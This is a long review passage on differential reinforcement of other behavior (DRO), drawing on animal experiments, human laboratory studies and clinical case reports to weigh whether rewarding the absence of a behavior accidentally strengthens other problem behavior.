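Results in rats are similarly mixed. Welker and McAuley (1978), in *Regarding the functional equivalence of response-independent events and extinction*, trained rats to press a lever that delivered food about once a minute. They then stopped the food for one group and gave three others pellets regardless of pressing, on average every 30, 60 or 120 seconds. Pressing fell at about the same rate in the 30-second, 120-second and no-food groups. It fell more slowly in the 60-second group, perhaps because those rats were still getting food as often as before, which made the change harder to notice.

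Free food can also revive an extinguished response. Rescorla and Skucy (1969) extinguished bar-pressing in rats and then gave them free pellets. Rats that had originally earned their food by pressing began pressing again, at higher rates than rats whose earlier food had been free. Ingvarsson and Fernandez list this experiment among the studies that looked for idiosyncratic behavior under free food, but they complain that some of those studies relied on a single response.

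*Antecedent reinforcement schedule training and operant response reinstatement in rats* (Franks and Lattal, 1976) found that the size of the revival depended on the rats' earlier training. The researchers trained three rats on a schedule that produced fast pressing and, at other times, on one that produced slow pressing. After each kind of training, they withheld food until the rat had almost stopped pressing, then delivered a free pellet every 30 seconds. Pressing returned at a higher rate after the fast training. Accidental reinforcement cannot easily explain how this began, because the first pellet never came within ten minutes of a press and the rats were pressing equally rarely beforehand. The researchers concluded that the food had become a cue for pressing. The effect generally weakened within and across sessions.

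The same thing can happen under DRO. Franks and Lattal cite three earlier studies in which the reinforcer returned after extinction only if the subject had gone a set time without responding. The first few deliveries still brought the old response back, until the new rule took effect. If the boy's hitting used to earn him attention, and the therapist now gives him attention for not hitting, the first few rewards could prompt some hitting, so a brief increase at the start would not mean that the procedure had failed.

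### Pigeons that cancelled their own food

An omission rule withholds a reward whenever a particular response occurs. Its best-known failure followed from a discovery about how pigeons begin to peck. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe experiments in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain, without requiring the bird to do anything. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials. Accidental reinforcement by the food could not explain a bird's first peck, but it might explain later ones.

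Williams and Williams tested that possibility in 1969 by making each peck cancel the food. The key lit up for six seconds, and grain followed only if the bird had not pecked it. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, whose pecks had previously been followed by food, slowed down slightly under the rule but kept pecking through more than 1,000 trials. Researchers call this persistence *negative automaintenance*. The birds lost food by pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which models the experiment on a computer, notes that only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90 percent of the available food.

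The idea of cancelling the reward came from work on salivation. Lewon and Domjan mention a dog named Vicki who kept salivating at a signal for food over 800 trials, even though salivating cancelled the food.

An omission rule changes the consequences of a response, so it works only as far as those consequences control the response. These pigeons pecked because the light was paired with food, and the rule did not remove that pairing. Whenever a bird held back, it saw the light and then received grain, the sequence that makes pigeons peck, so each success helped restore the behavior the rule was meant to stop.

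DRO could run into the same problem if the reward, or a sign that it was coming, prompted the target response. Suppose a child flaps his hands when excited, and seeing a token excites him. A therapist who gives him tokens for not flapping may reduce the flapping but never eliminate it, however consistently she applies the rule. A different reward might work better.

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the food. When it was white, pecking made no difference, and the researchers matched the frequency of food to what the bird had obtained on red trials. The birds were sensitive to this omission rule, but it did not eliminate their pecking. In another experiment, whose abstract appears on Behaviorist Book Club, four crows that had learned to peck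 a lit key for food pecked markedly less once a peck ended the trial without food. Pecking also declined rapidly in pigeons with no earlier laboratory experience. The effectiveness of an omission rule evidently varies a good deal, even for one response in one species.

### DRO compared with free food

To find out what the DRO rule adds, researchers need comparison animals that receive just as much food without having to refrain from pressing. Davis and Bitterman used such a comparison, called a *yoked control*, in 1971. According to the original abstract, reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, rats first pressed a lever that produced food about every 30 seconds. One group then moved to DRO with a 10-second interval, while the yoked group received food whenever the DRO group earned it, whether or not the yoked rats pressed. After extensive retraining, the researchers repeated the comparison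 with a 30-second interval, alternating DRO days with days when pressing produced food again.

Both times, pressing fell faster and further under DRO than in the yoked rats. Davis and Bitterman attributed much of the difference to accidental reinforcement of the yoked rats' pressing.

How often free food arrives just after a press depends on how fast the animal presses. If presses came at random, averaging one a second, free food would arrive within two seconds of a press about 86 percent of the time. At an average of one press every ten seconds, the figure would be 18 percent. Free food therefore often rewards a frequent response by accident, but does so less often as the response becomes rarer. This may be why free food can slow the decline of a trained response without preventing it.

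In 1988, Imam and Lattal examined the role of timing. Their pigeons earned food for pecking about once every three minutes throughout the experiment. The researchers then added a second source of food at the same average rate. In some conditions this extra food was free, and in others it followed a DRO schedule, coming only after the bird had gone at least two seconds without pecking. According to the original abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Effects of alternative reinforcement sources*, DRO reduced pecking more than free food did in most cases. The delay between a peck and the next food was consistently longer under DRO, and birds pecked less when that delay was longer.

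This is better evidence that timing matters than the similar result from Rieg and colleagues' rats, where a longer delay was also a heavier penalty. Here a peck could delay the extra food by only about two seconds, a trivial loss when meals are minutes apart. Extinction can't explain the difference either, since pecking still earned food in both conditions. The simplest explanation is that the short pause stopped the extra food from arriving right after a peck.

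In these two experiments, accidental reinforcement is a good explanation of why free food suppresses the target response less than DRO does. Imam and Lattal measured only pecks and delays, so their results cannot show whether accidental reinforcement also strengthens other behavior. Davis and Bitterman did observe other behavior and saw every rat on DRO develop the same habit of waiting at the food cup, but they found no direct evidence that the waiting reduced lever pressing.

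A rat has to go to the cup to eat, so waiting there is hardly an arbitrary habit. DRO may have strengthened the waiting, or the rats may have gone to the cup because food was about to appear there. Comparing how long the DRO rats and the yoked rats spent at the cup would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What the birds did instead

One of Timberlake and Lucas's experiments is more relevant to the worry about DRO, because observers recorded the behavior that replaced the target response. Four untrained pigeons could receive food every 15 seconds, but a bird lost that food if it was in a small area around the hopper at any of the checks made every three seconds. The researchers exempted the first three seconds so that a bird had time to leave after eating. In DRO terms, this was roughly a whole-interval schedule without resetting, and the target response was the routine at the wall.

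All four birds developed the routine anyway. One soon gave it up and stood almost motionless away from the hopper. Two others gradually did less of it and spent more time circling and bobbing their heads toward the middle of the chamber. The fourth kept stepping and bobbing at the wall despite losing food.

Pigeons in the earlier experiments had shown both replacements when food was free. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that the birds had a limited hierarchy of feeding-related behavior, so when a rule suppressed one pattern, another predictable one took its place. If children are similar, a therapist could learn more about likely side effects by watching what a child does while rewards arrive freely than by guessing which action a token might happen to follow. For instance, a child who whines whenever he expects a treat may well whine during DRO.

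Four pigeons, one of which never gave up the original behavior, are weak evidence for that conclusion. The experiment also had no yoked birds. Circling may have increased because food now followed it more often, or because the birds had to fill the time they no longer spent at the wall.

The chamber also differs from a classroom. Hungry animals in a nearly empty box have little to do except look for food, and none of these experiments gave them a second response that had also earned the reward in the past. The pigeons had never needed to circle or stand aside to get fed. A boy's screaming may have earned him attention for years, which could make it much more likely to replace hitting than the pigeon results suggest.

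## Laboratory experiments that counted the other responses

Researchers can't count everything a child does in a classroom instead of hitting himself, but in a laboratory they can limit the count to two responses. They reward one response for a while, then put it on DRO and count both. If the rewards strengthen whatever else the person is doing, the second response should become more frequent. Four studies published between 2015 and 2020 followed roughly this plan, three with students at computers and one with children.

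### A response that never paid

Jessel, Borrero and Becraft published the earliest of the four in 2015, and Behaviorist Book Club's *Differential reinforcement of other behavior increases untargeted behavior* reproduces their abstract. Thirteen college students used a computer program that recorded a target response and one other response, which it never rewarded. The program changed the rule for the target response without warning, taking the students through DRO, extinction and *fixed-time* delivery, a form of NCR in which reinforcers come at regular intervals.

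All 13 students made the other response more often than the target response during at least one exposure to DRO. Under extinction, the other response increased slightly but never became more frequent than the target response. Under fixed-time delivery, seven students never made the other response. The researchers concluded that the results give some support to the idea that DRO strengthens other behavior.

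The DRO result compares the rates of two responses, so it depends as much on the target response as on the other one. For example, a student might make 2 target responses and 5 other responses a minute under DRO, then 20 target responses and 8 other responses a minute under extinction. The other response is more frequent under extinction, but it outnumbers the target response only under DRO. Because DRO is good at reducing the target response, a few stray clicks could be enough to outnumber it.

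The fixed-time result doesn't have this problem. More than half of the students never started making the second response, even though it was available and the reinforcers were free. They may have had no reason to try it. Nobody told them the rule had changed, and reinforcers kept coming, so a student who carried on as before would have noticed little difference.

### The same supply of points without the rule

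Rey and colleagues published two studies in 2020 that compared DRO with a matched supply of free points. In the shorter one, university students had two options on a screen. Clicking the target option earned points on a *variable-ratio* schedule, which delivers a reward after an unpredictable number of responses, as a slot machine does. Such schedules usually produce fast, steady responding. The researchers then compared DRO with extinction and with a yoked control, in which points came at varying times, matched to the supply under DRO, regardless of what the student clicked.

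DRO produced the lowest rate of target responses and the highest rate of alternative responses. This pattern would be expected if DRO accidentally reinforced the alternative responses, and the yoked control makes it unlikely that the points alone caused it.

However, a student with one mouse cannot click two things at once. As with the boy's screaming, the alternative could have increased just by filling the time that the target response left free. A fairer comparison would use the share of that free time spent on the alternative in each condition.

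Rey and colleagues ran two experiments with the same two-option design but kept students on DRO for longer than earlier researchers had. Other responding again rose most under DRO, but in most cases it then declined while the target response stayed low.

Either something temporary must have encouraged the extra clicks, or the students got bored with a button that did nothing. The time freed by making fewer target clicks doesn't explain the decline by itself, because the extra clicks could have continued for as long as that time was free. The decline resembles the fading advantage in the *t*/(1 − *s*) model, in which an activity improves the chance of a reward only while the target response is still common.

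Target clicks did not return as the second response declined, so competition from that response cannot have kept them low. Some unrecorded activity could have competed with them instead, but it seems at least as likely that participants sat still and collected points.

### What happened when the points were free

Ingvarsson and Fernandez examined the same two studies, but to find out whether free rewards strengthen behavior by accident, so they concentrated on the yoked condition. In one study, three of the nine students responded more for a while when points were free, but none of them did so consistently when the condition was repeated. The contingency strength of the alternative response in that condition was −0.55 overall. In the other study, four of nine students had a session in which the contingency strength was positive, but again the effect did not recur.

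The figure of −0.55 comes from the control condition, not DRO. Because the value was negative, the free points gave students little reason to keep making the alternative response. The value could have been quite different under DRO, where target responses earned nothing and alternative responses did not delay the points. Tracking contingency strength minute by minute under DRO would be a useful test. If the points were strengthening the alternative response, it should have increased most in the students for whom its contingency strength was highest early on.

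The size of the figure is also puzzling, since points delivered by a clock, regardless of responses, should give a value near zero. The counting method may explain it. Suppose points come at random, every 5 seconds on average. The chance of a point in the second after a response is 18 percent, while the chance of at least one during a 10-second stretch without responses is 86 percent. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.68, even though responses have no effect on points. The students may also have tended to make alternative responses when no point was due. Either way, −0.55 is better evidence that free points did not favor the alternative than that they discouraged it.

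Older experiments on free rewards had similar results. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe one by Ono, who gave 20 undergraduates three levers and delivered rewards every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or varying times. Only three developed a consistent ritual.

An experiment by Catania and Cutts offers more support for accidental reinforcement. Pressing one button produced a reward about every 30 seconds, and pressing a second button never did. Most people pressed both. The researchers then added a *changeover delay*, which prevents the first button from delivering a reward immediately after someone switches to it. Pressing on the second button stopped. This suggests that rewards had often arrived soon after a press on the second button and had kept people pressing it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez are not convinced, because adding the delay may affect behavior in other ways.

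Researchers could use a similar delay to study DRO. The program would withhold each point until a few seconds after the last click on the second button. If clicks on that button still increased, the points could hardly be strengthening them by arriving just afterward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez propose much the same test for NCR. They would look for behavior that increases under free rewards, then delay the next reward whenever that behavior occurred. If the behavior persisted, the rewards would probably be prompting it.

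### Children with a second trained response

Pressing the second button in Jessel's experiment had never earned the students a reward, so it was a poor stand-in for a behavior with a history of reward, such as screaming. Hangen and colleagues adapted Jessel's procedure to include a previously rewarded response. They worked with five children, some with intellectual and developmental disabilities and some with no known diagnosis. Besides the target response, they counted a "target-other" response, which had earned reinforcers in the past, and "nontarget-other" responses, which had not.

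Other behavior increased in at least one DRO condition for every child, but this is a lenient standard. If chance alone made other behavior equally likely to rise or fall, a child who went through three DRO conditions would show at least one rise 88 percent of the time, and all five children would do so about half the time. The result alone is therefore weak evidence that DRO caused the increases.

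The children made the untrained responses more often under extinction than under DRO, so they did not need rewards to start making them. Hangen and colleagues suggest that extinction-induced variability may explain why both kinds of other response increased under DRO.

That explanation fits the untrained responses better than the trained one. For three of the five children, the trained alternative fell to a low rate under extinction, along with the target response. If losing rewards was enough to make the children return to the trained alternative, they should have done so under extinction too. Perhaps they did so briefly and stopped when it earned nothing. Under DRO, a reward could have followed it and kept it going a little longer, or the sight of the reward could have reminded them of what used to earn rewards.

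*Resurgence* is the return of an old response when a newer one is no longer rewarded. Hudnall (2015), in *Resurgence of lever pressing during a DRO challenge*, tested in rats whether DRO could cause it. The rats first earned a reward for every 20 presses of a left lever. If DRO can cause resurgence in children, a child's history may predict side effects better than what the child happens to be doing when a reward arrives. For example, a child who once screamed for attention and later hit for it instead could start screaming again when DRO begins.

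A child who stops to enjoy a reward, such as a snack, has less time for everything else, which further complicates the children's results. Unless the researchers subtracted that time, they would have found fewer untrained responses under DRO than under extinction even if the children were equally inclined to make them.

### Which explanation fits

The table sets the main results against three explanations of what DRO does.

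| Result | Accidental reinforcement | Extinction | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students made more alternative responses under DRO than with free points | Fits | Fits | Fits only if the responses filled free time |
| Students made more of them under DRO than under extinction | Fits | Does not fit | Fits only if the responses filled free time |
| The increase usually faded while the target response stayed low | Fits the fading if contingency is needed, but not the low target rate | Fits | Fits the low target rate |
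| Children made more untrained responses under extinction than under DRO | Does not fit | Fits | Does not explain it |

A combination of these fits the student results better than any one alone. A student might be clicking the target button about once a second when the program switches to DRO with a 5-second interval. If every click restarts the interval and the clicks come at random, the chance that a click will be followed by five seconds without another is less than 1 percent. The student would earn almost nothing and could not tell the new rule from extinction.

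Under DRO, a student who tries the other button gets a point five seconds later, so that button now seems to produce points. Eventually the student pauses, sees that points come anyway, and stops clicking altogether. Under extinction, trying the other button earns nothing, and the student soon gives it up. With free points, the student has no reason to try it, because the old button still seems to work. The other response should therefore be most frequent under DRO, less frequent under extinction, and least frequent with free points, which is roughly what Jessel's students did.

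In this sequence, extinction gets the other response started, and the points maintain it for a while. The student then drops it after learning that only target clicks matter. This explanation is a conjecture and does not fit the children's untrained responses well, but a simple change to the experiment could test it. If students were told when DRO began and how it worked, they would have no need to explore, and the second button should gain very few clicks.

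Some people seem to discover the rule suddenly. In O'Neill and colleagues' one-button computer task, one participant kept clicking at the usual rate for the first three minutes of DRO, then slowed sharply in the last 30 seconds and stopped completely in the next phase with the same rule. Two others had not slowed down by the end of their first DRO phase, which lasted three and a half minutes, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. People evidently differ a good deal in how quickly they notice that not clicking is rewarded.

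The effect of DRO can also depend on the surroundings. In *ABA and ABC Renewal during Ongoing Omission Training*, Finch, Williams and Kestner (2022) had 25 people earn points by clicking a rectangle on a screen with a colored background. They then changed the color and put clicking on DRO. Finally, they changed the color again, either back to the original or to a new one, while DRO continued. Clicking returned in 24 of the 25 people. The researchers call this *renewal* and warn clinicians to expect it when a client moves to a new setting, even if the procedure has not changed.

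The participants may have taken the new color as a sign that the rule had changed and clicked to find out. Some went through the sequence a second time. Clicking returned again in three of five people when the original color came back, but in only one of four when the color was new. People who had already learned that the color made no difference would have had less reason to check. The groups are very small, though, and renewal does not rule out a competing habit, because habits can depend on the surroundings too.

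### From clicks to problem behavior

Clicking a useless button takes almost no effort and brings no other reward. Screaming can bring attention or end a lesson, and either could maintain it long after the tokens had stopped reinforcing it. The decline that Rey and colleagues saw is therefore weak evidence that a child's new problem behavior would disappear without help. But screaming is tiring and people may object to it, so it could also be harder to strengthen than a click.

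Counting only one alternative, such as presses of a second button, can underestimate or overestimate the effect. Suppose DRO accidentally strengthens one activity, and a student is equally likely to be doing any of ten things when the first point arrives. For nine out of ten students, the strengthened activity would be something other than pressing the second button, such as tapping a foot, which the computer would not record. But a nearly blank screen with two buttons also encourages people to try the second one, so presses of it could increase more than any single activity would in a classroom.

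Later computer experiments have done little to fill this gap. Finch's participants had one rectangle to click. O'Neill and colleagues used a single button during DRO, as earlier studies of faulty implementation had done, because in ordinary DRO people measure only the target response. They also gave participants a pen and paper, a Slinky, a spinning top and a popping toy to use when they were not clicking. This setup was well suited to observing how other behavior develops, but the experiment measured only clicks.

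Ingvarsson and Fernandez recommend borrowing the ethogram, an inventory of everything an animal does, from research on animal behavior. It allows an observer to record a whole repertoire instead of one or two chosen responses. They suggest it for NCR, but it would suit DRO equally well. Staddon and Simmelhag needed records of this kind to see that their pigeons' pecking had not developed from the behavior that food had been following.

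Another limitation is that the experiments were short. O'Neill and colleagues warn that phases as short as theirs may capture people's first reactions to a new rule rather than the behavior they would settle into. In Rey and colleagues' shorter experiments, the increase in other responding looked like a straightforward effect of DRO, but it no longer did in the longer experiments, after students had spent more time under the rule. Even the longer experiments were brief compared with a treatment that lasts for months, with an interval that keeps growing.

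Adults may also keep pressing a button because they believe it works, regardless of what the points have strengthened. Ingvarsson and Fernandez give an example from Aeschleman and colleagues, who told people to keep the word "good" on a screen or to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing the participants did affected the words. Those who were trying to prevent "bad" and rarely or never saw it were the most confident that they had found a way to control the word.

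Behavior that appears to follow a reward schedule can come from such a belief. *Human Operant Performance* examined students whose button pressing had seemed sensitive to whether points depended on the number of presses or on time. When points depended on time in both parts of the task, two students pressed slowly in both. The researchers then withheld points for the first few presses in one part, and these students began pressing fast there. They may have concluded that they now had to press several times for each point. A third student pressed faster in the part that paid less often. Animals do not usually respond to these schedules this way, and the researchers thought it plausible that the students were following rules they had worked out themselves.

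A student under DRO could likewise decide that the second button produces points and keep clicking it until that belief proves wrong. The data would look the same as if clicking had been accidentally reinforced and then declined. A young child, or a person with little language, might be slower both to form such a belief and to give it up.

The results were very different with infants, who cannot form verbal rules. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe work by Bloom and Esposito in which three-month-olds made as many sounds when an adult gave them attention regardless of what they did as when the attention followed their sounds. In a second experiment, the adult used DRO, giving attention only after 5 seconds without a sound, and the infants were as vocal as when attention did not depend on their behavior. Attention probably prompts babies to make sounds, so rewarding silence with attention kept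 prompting the sounds it was supposed to reduce.

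## What clinical case studies report about other problem behavior

People who come to a clinic for treatment may have screamed, bitten or hurt themselves for years, and have often been rewarded for it. Clinical studies can therefore show side effects that experiments with a useless button on a screen cannot. Most of these studies follow only a few people, but in detail.

In a *single-case design*, each person serves as their own comparison. Researchers count the target response for some days without treatment, introduce DRO, and often withdraw it to see whether the response returns. If the response falls whenever treatment starts and rises whenever it stops, coincidence is unlikely. Withdrawing a treatment for dangerous behavior can be unethical, so researchers sometimes start treatment on different dates for different people and check whether each person improves once their own treatment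 starts.

Small clinical case studies are good for learning whether DRO changed the behavior being counted, but not for finding uncommon side effects. If DRO gave one client in ten a new problem behavior, a team treating three people would have a 73 percent chance of seeing no cases. Even if a case occurred, a team that counted only the target response could miss it.

### A boy who scratched himself

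*Effects and Side Effects of DRO as Treatment for Self-Injurious Behavior* (Cowdery, Iwata and Pace, 1990) describes the treatment of a 9-year-old boy who scratched himself severely. He scratched mainly when he was alone, so attention probably did not maintain the behavior. The scratching itself seems to have been rewarding, perhaps because it produced a sensation or relieved an itch. Behavior analysts call this *automatic reinforcement*, and it rules out ordinary extinction because no adult can withhold the sensation.

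The researchers rewarded him for short periods without scratching and lengthened the periods as he succeeded. The treatment worked, and since the scratching presumably still felt the same, the improvement must have come from the rewards he gained or lost.

The treatment also had emotional side effects, and a missed reward is a likely trigger for them. Misses become more likely if the therapist lengthens the interval before the behavior has become rare. If a child scratched at random moments, on average once every 10 minutes, he would get through a 2-minute interval without scratching 82 percent of the time, but a 30-minute interval only 5 percent.

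The timing of an outburst can help explain it. If a child starts crying just after he misses a token, that token cannot have accidentally reinforced the crying, because he never received it. If he cries more and more after several tokens have arrived while he was crying, accidental reinforcement is a better explanation. A daily total of crying would not distinguish these two cases.

### Three women who wanted attention

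*The Role of Attention in the Treatment of Attention-Maintained Self-Injurious Behavior* (Vollmer, Iwata and colleagues, 1993) provides the most useful clinical evidence on side effects. It compared DRO with noncontingent reinforcement (NCR) in three women with developmental disabilities whose self-injury was maintained by attention from other people. Both treatments used attention as the reinforcer, and both reduced self-injury.

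One of the three women became more aggressive and disruptive under DRO, though this later stopped. A second had bursts of self-injury, and the third showed neither problem. Heinicke's evidence that noncontingent reinforcement (NCR) has milder side effects than DRO came from this study.

The researchers blamed extinction, mainly because the women received so few reinforcers under DRO. A DRO schedule on which a person earns nothing is extinction in practice. By the end of the DRO treatment, one woman received attention about every 12 minutes (0.08 reinforcers a minute), another about every 33 minutes (0.03), and the third not at all, compared with every 5 minutes (0.2) under NCR.

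Accidental reinforcement requires a reinforcer to coincide with the behavior, and at these rates that would have happened very rarely. Suppose a woman was aggressive a tenth of the time and reinforcers arrived regardless of what she was doing. Under DRO, at 0.08 reinforcers a minute, one would coincide with aggression about once every two hours, compared with once every 50 minutes under NCR. If accidental reinforcement were causing the aggression, NCR should have caused more of it than DRO.

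The bursts of self-injury are even harder to attribute to accidental reinforcement of other behavior, because DRO never rewarded self-injury. When a response is no longer reinforced, it can surge temporarily, a familiar effect of extinction called an *extinction burst*. The boy who hits his head for attention might hit harder and faster for a while when adults stop responding.

These rates are from the end of treatment, so they do not show exactly how much attention the first woman was getting when she was most aggressive. But a woman who still injures herself often will not earn much attention under DRO, so the rate was probably low early on too.

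Aggression may also have brought this woman attention in the past. If so, she had a reason to try it when self-injury stopped working, and to stop if aggression did not work either. Extinction would still have started the aggression, but her history would explain why she became aggressive rather than doing something else. Similarly, the children in Hangen and colleagues' experiment sometimes returned to a response that had once earned them rewards.

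If the researchers had counted only self-injury, the first woman's treatment would have looked like a clear success. They also counted aggression and disruption, found a problem in one of only three people, and kept counting long enough to see that it was temporary.

### Which half of DRO did the work

In *Analysis of the Reinforcement and Extinction Components in DRO Contingencies with Self-Injury*, the same research group (Mazaleski, Iwata and colleagues, 1993) then treated three women whose self-injury brought them attention. The researchers tested which other things each woman liked or did not like, and used these as rewards for going without self-injury. This let them vary separately whether self-injury still brought attention and whether its absence earned something else.

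| Condition | Attention for self-injury | Reward for its absence | Self-injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | No | High in all three women |
| DRO without extinction | Yes | Yes | Still high in two |
| DRO with extinction | No | Yes | Low in all three |
| Extinction alone | No | No | Low in all three |

Extinction alone worked for all three women, while the rewards alone worked for at most one. A therapist's stickers for not hitting are therefore unlikely to help a child much if his teacher still rushes over each time he hits.

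McDowell's version of the matching law gives one reason. Suppose a woman gets attention for self-injury 200 times an hour, and all the other rewards in her life are worth as much to her as getting attention 50 times an hour. The equation predicts that she will injure herself at 80 percent of her maximum rate. Adding 50 equally valuable rewards an hour for other behavior would lower this only to 67 percent, while no longer giving attention for self-injury would lower it to zero.

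Someone who injures herself every few seconds may not even receive the extra rewards, because she will rarely get through a 30-second interval. Free rewards avoid this problem, which may be why they helped the three boys whose problem behavior still earned them breaks.

Mazaleski and colleagues concluded that extinction may be critical to DRO, which seems right for self-injury that brings attention. Extinction cannot be critical in every case, because the boy who scratched himself improved even though no one could withhold whatever scratching gave him. Losing a reward probably matters more when adults do not control the original reinforcer.

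If extinction alone is enough to stop the self-injury, DRO can work without strengthening a competing activity. The tokens could still strengthen screaming as a side effect, but the researchers summarize results only for self-injury.

### How well DRO works overall

Reviews support DRO as a treatment for problem behavior, though they report less about the size of its effect than one might expect. Weston, Hodges and Davis (2018), in *Differential Reinforcement of Other Behaviors to Treat Challenging Behaviors Among Children*, found 45 studies of DRO in people with autism and graded them against eight quality indicators from the Council for Exceptional Children, an American special education organization.

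Savage (2024), in *EBP Brief Packet*, a guide for teachers and therapists, reports that 58 single-case studies support differential reinforcement for people with autism from infancy to age 22. Under the standard the guide uses, five such studies are enough to call a practice evidence-based. However, the 58 include studies of DRA and other methods as well as DRO, so one can conclude little about DRO specifically from the total. Some of the studies focus on teaching a child to communicate or play rather than on reducing a problem behavior.

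Tics are an exception, because researchers have averaged results across studies. A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound, such as a blink or a grunt, and often follows an uncomfortable urge that the tic relieves. *Efficacy of differential reinforcement of other behaviors therapy for tic disorder* (Mohamed, Xue and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight studies with a total of 79 children, who earned money for suppressing their tics. Most sessions lasted only five minutes.

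The children had fewer tics under DRO. In the largest study, the average for 21 children fell from 4.4 to 2.7 tics a minute. In a study of four children, it fell from 16.7 to 1.8. None of the eight studies had a control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other causes, such as the children getting used to being observed.

The pooled result is a reduction of 10.25, which the paper labels a "standardized mean difference". That would normally mean 10.25 standard deviations, a measure of how much children vary, and a change that large would be extraordinary. In the largest study, the change was about half a standard deviation. The pooled number looks more like an average drop of 10 tics a minute. Either way, the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what any one child should expect.

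The tic studies would have been a good place to look for accidental reinforcement. The usual interval was 10 seconds, so a child who suppressed every tic could earn 30 rewards in five minutes. Any other habit the child repeated during those intervals would often have coincided with a reward. Mohamed and colleagues raise the possibility that a child could earn money for suppressing a tic while spitting or screaming, and call for research on how to prevent it. But they selected studies that reported tics per minute and pooled only that outcome.

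They also describe how strengthening other behavior might help. A child may tense the muscles that oppose a tic, and the reward may strengthen this tensing until it becomes a habit. Alternatively, holding back a tic may give the child time to get used to the urge, which then weakens. What else the child does while holding back the tic matters only in the first explanation, where the treatment depends on rewarding an activity that nobody specified. Recording muscle tension during treatment could help to decide between the two explanations.

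### DRO against DRA

Rewarding the absence of a behavior can strengthen the wrong behavior, and the obvious remedy is to reward a useful one instead, as in differential reinforcement of alternative behavior (DRA). In Hedquist and Roscoe's *A Comparison of Differential Reinforcement Procedures for Treating Automatically Reinforced Behavior*, the three people with autism spent more time working, completed more tasks and showed less *stereotypy* (repetitive movements or sounds) under DRA than under DRO. The therapists did not block or interrupt the stereotypy in either treatment, so physical prevention could not explain the results.

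These researchers did measure something other than the target response, and DRO did worse on it, which makes sense. If the boy who hits himself 40 percent of the time spent 5 percent of his time working on a puzzle, only one token in twelve would arrive while he was working under the momentary rule. The other eleven would arrive while he was screaming, sitting or staring at the wall. If the therapist used DRA to reward work on the puzzle, every token would follow work.

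The evidence from direct comparisons is limited. Keeler (2016), in *Comparison of differential reinforcement procedures for treating automatically reinforced behavior*, a master's thesis from the same college, ran a similar comparison of the two methods with two people with autism. Neither method was clearly better on stereotypy, engagement or productivity. Hedquist and Roscoe's results favor DRA more clearly, but three people are too few to show that it is generally better. Task engagement is also a poor measure of whether a new problem behavior appeared, because a child who is not working could be sitting quietly or biting his hand.

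Problem behavior can also return during DRA. In *functional communication training*, a common form of DRA, a therapist teaches someone to ask for what the problem behavior used to bring, such as attention or a break. The therapist grants nearly every request at first, then gradually grants fewer because the initial rate is impractical to sustain all day. In *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018) found that destructive behavior returned in 19 of 25 cases as therapists granted fewer requests, and sometimes became worse than it had been before treatment.

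This is a relapse of the original problem, while the worry about DRO is that it creates a new one. But many of the side effects of both methods may have the same cause. A child whose requests stop working is in much the same position as one who stops earning tokens, and either may try something that used to work. DRO also has to move from frequent rewards to rare ones, so choosing it over DRA does not avoid this problem.

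Savage still recommends DRO when a behavior is unacceptable however rarely it occurs, such as hitting other children or running away, or when the learner already has other appropriate behaviors. The second condition is sensible if tokens do strengthen other behavior. They would mostly strengthen drawing and talking in a child who spends most of his free time that way, but they could strengthen screaming and spitting if those are a child's main alternatives to hitting.

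### Where someone counted another behavior

Repetitive behavior is convenient for studying side effects because a child often has several forms of it. If a therapist uses DRO to reduce a child's hand-flapping, the rewards could easily reinforce his humming by accident, because he already hums often and can hum while earning a reward for not flapping.

Rapp, Cook and colleagues (2017) set up this kind of comparison with four children with autism in *Decreasing Stereotypy Using NCR and DRO With Functionally Matched Stimulation*. For each child, they targeted the most frequent repetitive behavior and also tracked less frequent ones. They confirmed that the most frequent behavior continued when other people did not react to it.

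To draw conclusions about DRO from such counts, we need to know what the reward does on its own. Rapp and colleagues gave the children things they liked that provided stimulation similar to that of the target behavior. For a child who hums, this might be music. The stimulation reduced both the targeted behavior and the others. If a therapist then used music as the DRO reward and both humming and flapping decreased, the music could be reducing both behaviors and hiding a tendency for the DRO rule to increase one of them. Comparing DRO with the same amount of music given regardless of behavior would help separate the rule's effect from the reward's, as yoked controls did in the animal experiments.

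*Assessment and treatment of multiple topographies of self-injury* (Pace, 2011) describes a person who had two forms of self-injury with different causes. DRO nearly eliminated one of them, hand biting. In such a case, the other form is the first behavior to watch because the person already does it, it may take up some of the time once spent biting, and a reward for not biting could easily arrive while it is happening.

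Newer applications can leave it unclear whether other problem behavior increased. In the Italian prison program described in *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners*, staff kept daily records of only the three kinds of misconduct that could lose a man his sticker. All three fell sharply among the 16 men. The counts are probably accurate, because a second observer checked the records on three-quarters of the days and agreed with the staff every time. But they would not show whether a man had begun threatening others or refusing to leave his cell.

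The researchers asked the prisoners how they felt before the program and at its end. On a five-point scale, average agreement that they were happy rose from 2.1 to 3.8, and support for keeping the program permanently rose from 1 to 3.8. The prisoners seem unlikely to have given such answers if the program had led to a lot of other serious misconduct. But the lead author read the questions aloud to each man and wrote down his answers, and men who were earning pastries and phone calls had reasons to speak well of the program.

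### Why lasting harm is rarely reported

Clinicians seldom report that a badly timed reward during DRO left someone with a lasting new problem. This is some evidence that dramatic cases are uncommon, because therapists and parents would probably notice if a boy who had stopped hitting himself began biting people every day, even if they weren't formally recording it. They would be less likely to notice if he started grinding his teeth, or screamed for ten minutes a day instead of six.

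The records staff normally keep would not help much with the less obvious cases. Savage provides forms for counting an interfering behavior, timing it, or marking the intervals in which it occurs, but each has space to define only one behavior. On another form, the observer describes what happened before and after an incident, and an alert observer could mention a new problem in the space for notes. Someone who filled in only the single-behavior forms could record steady progress on that behavior while the child's screaming doubled.

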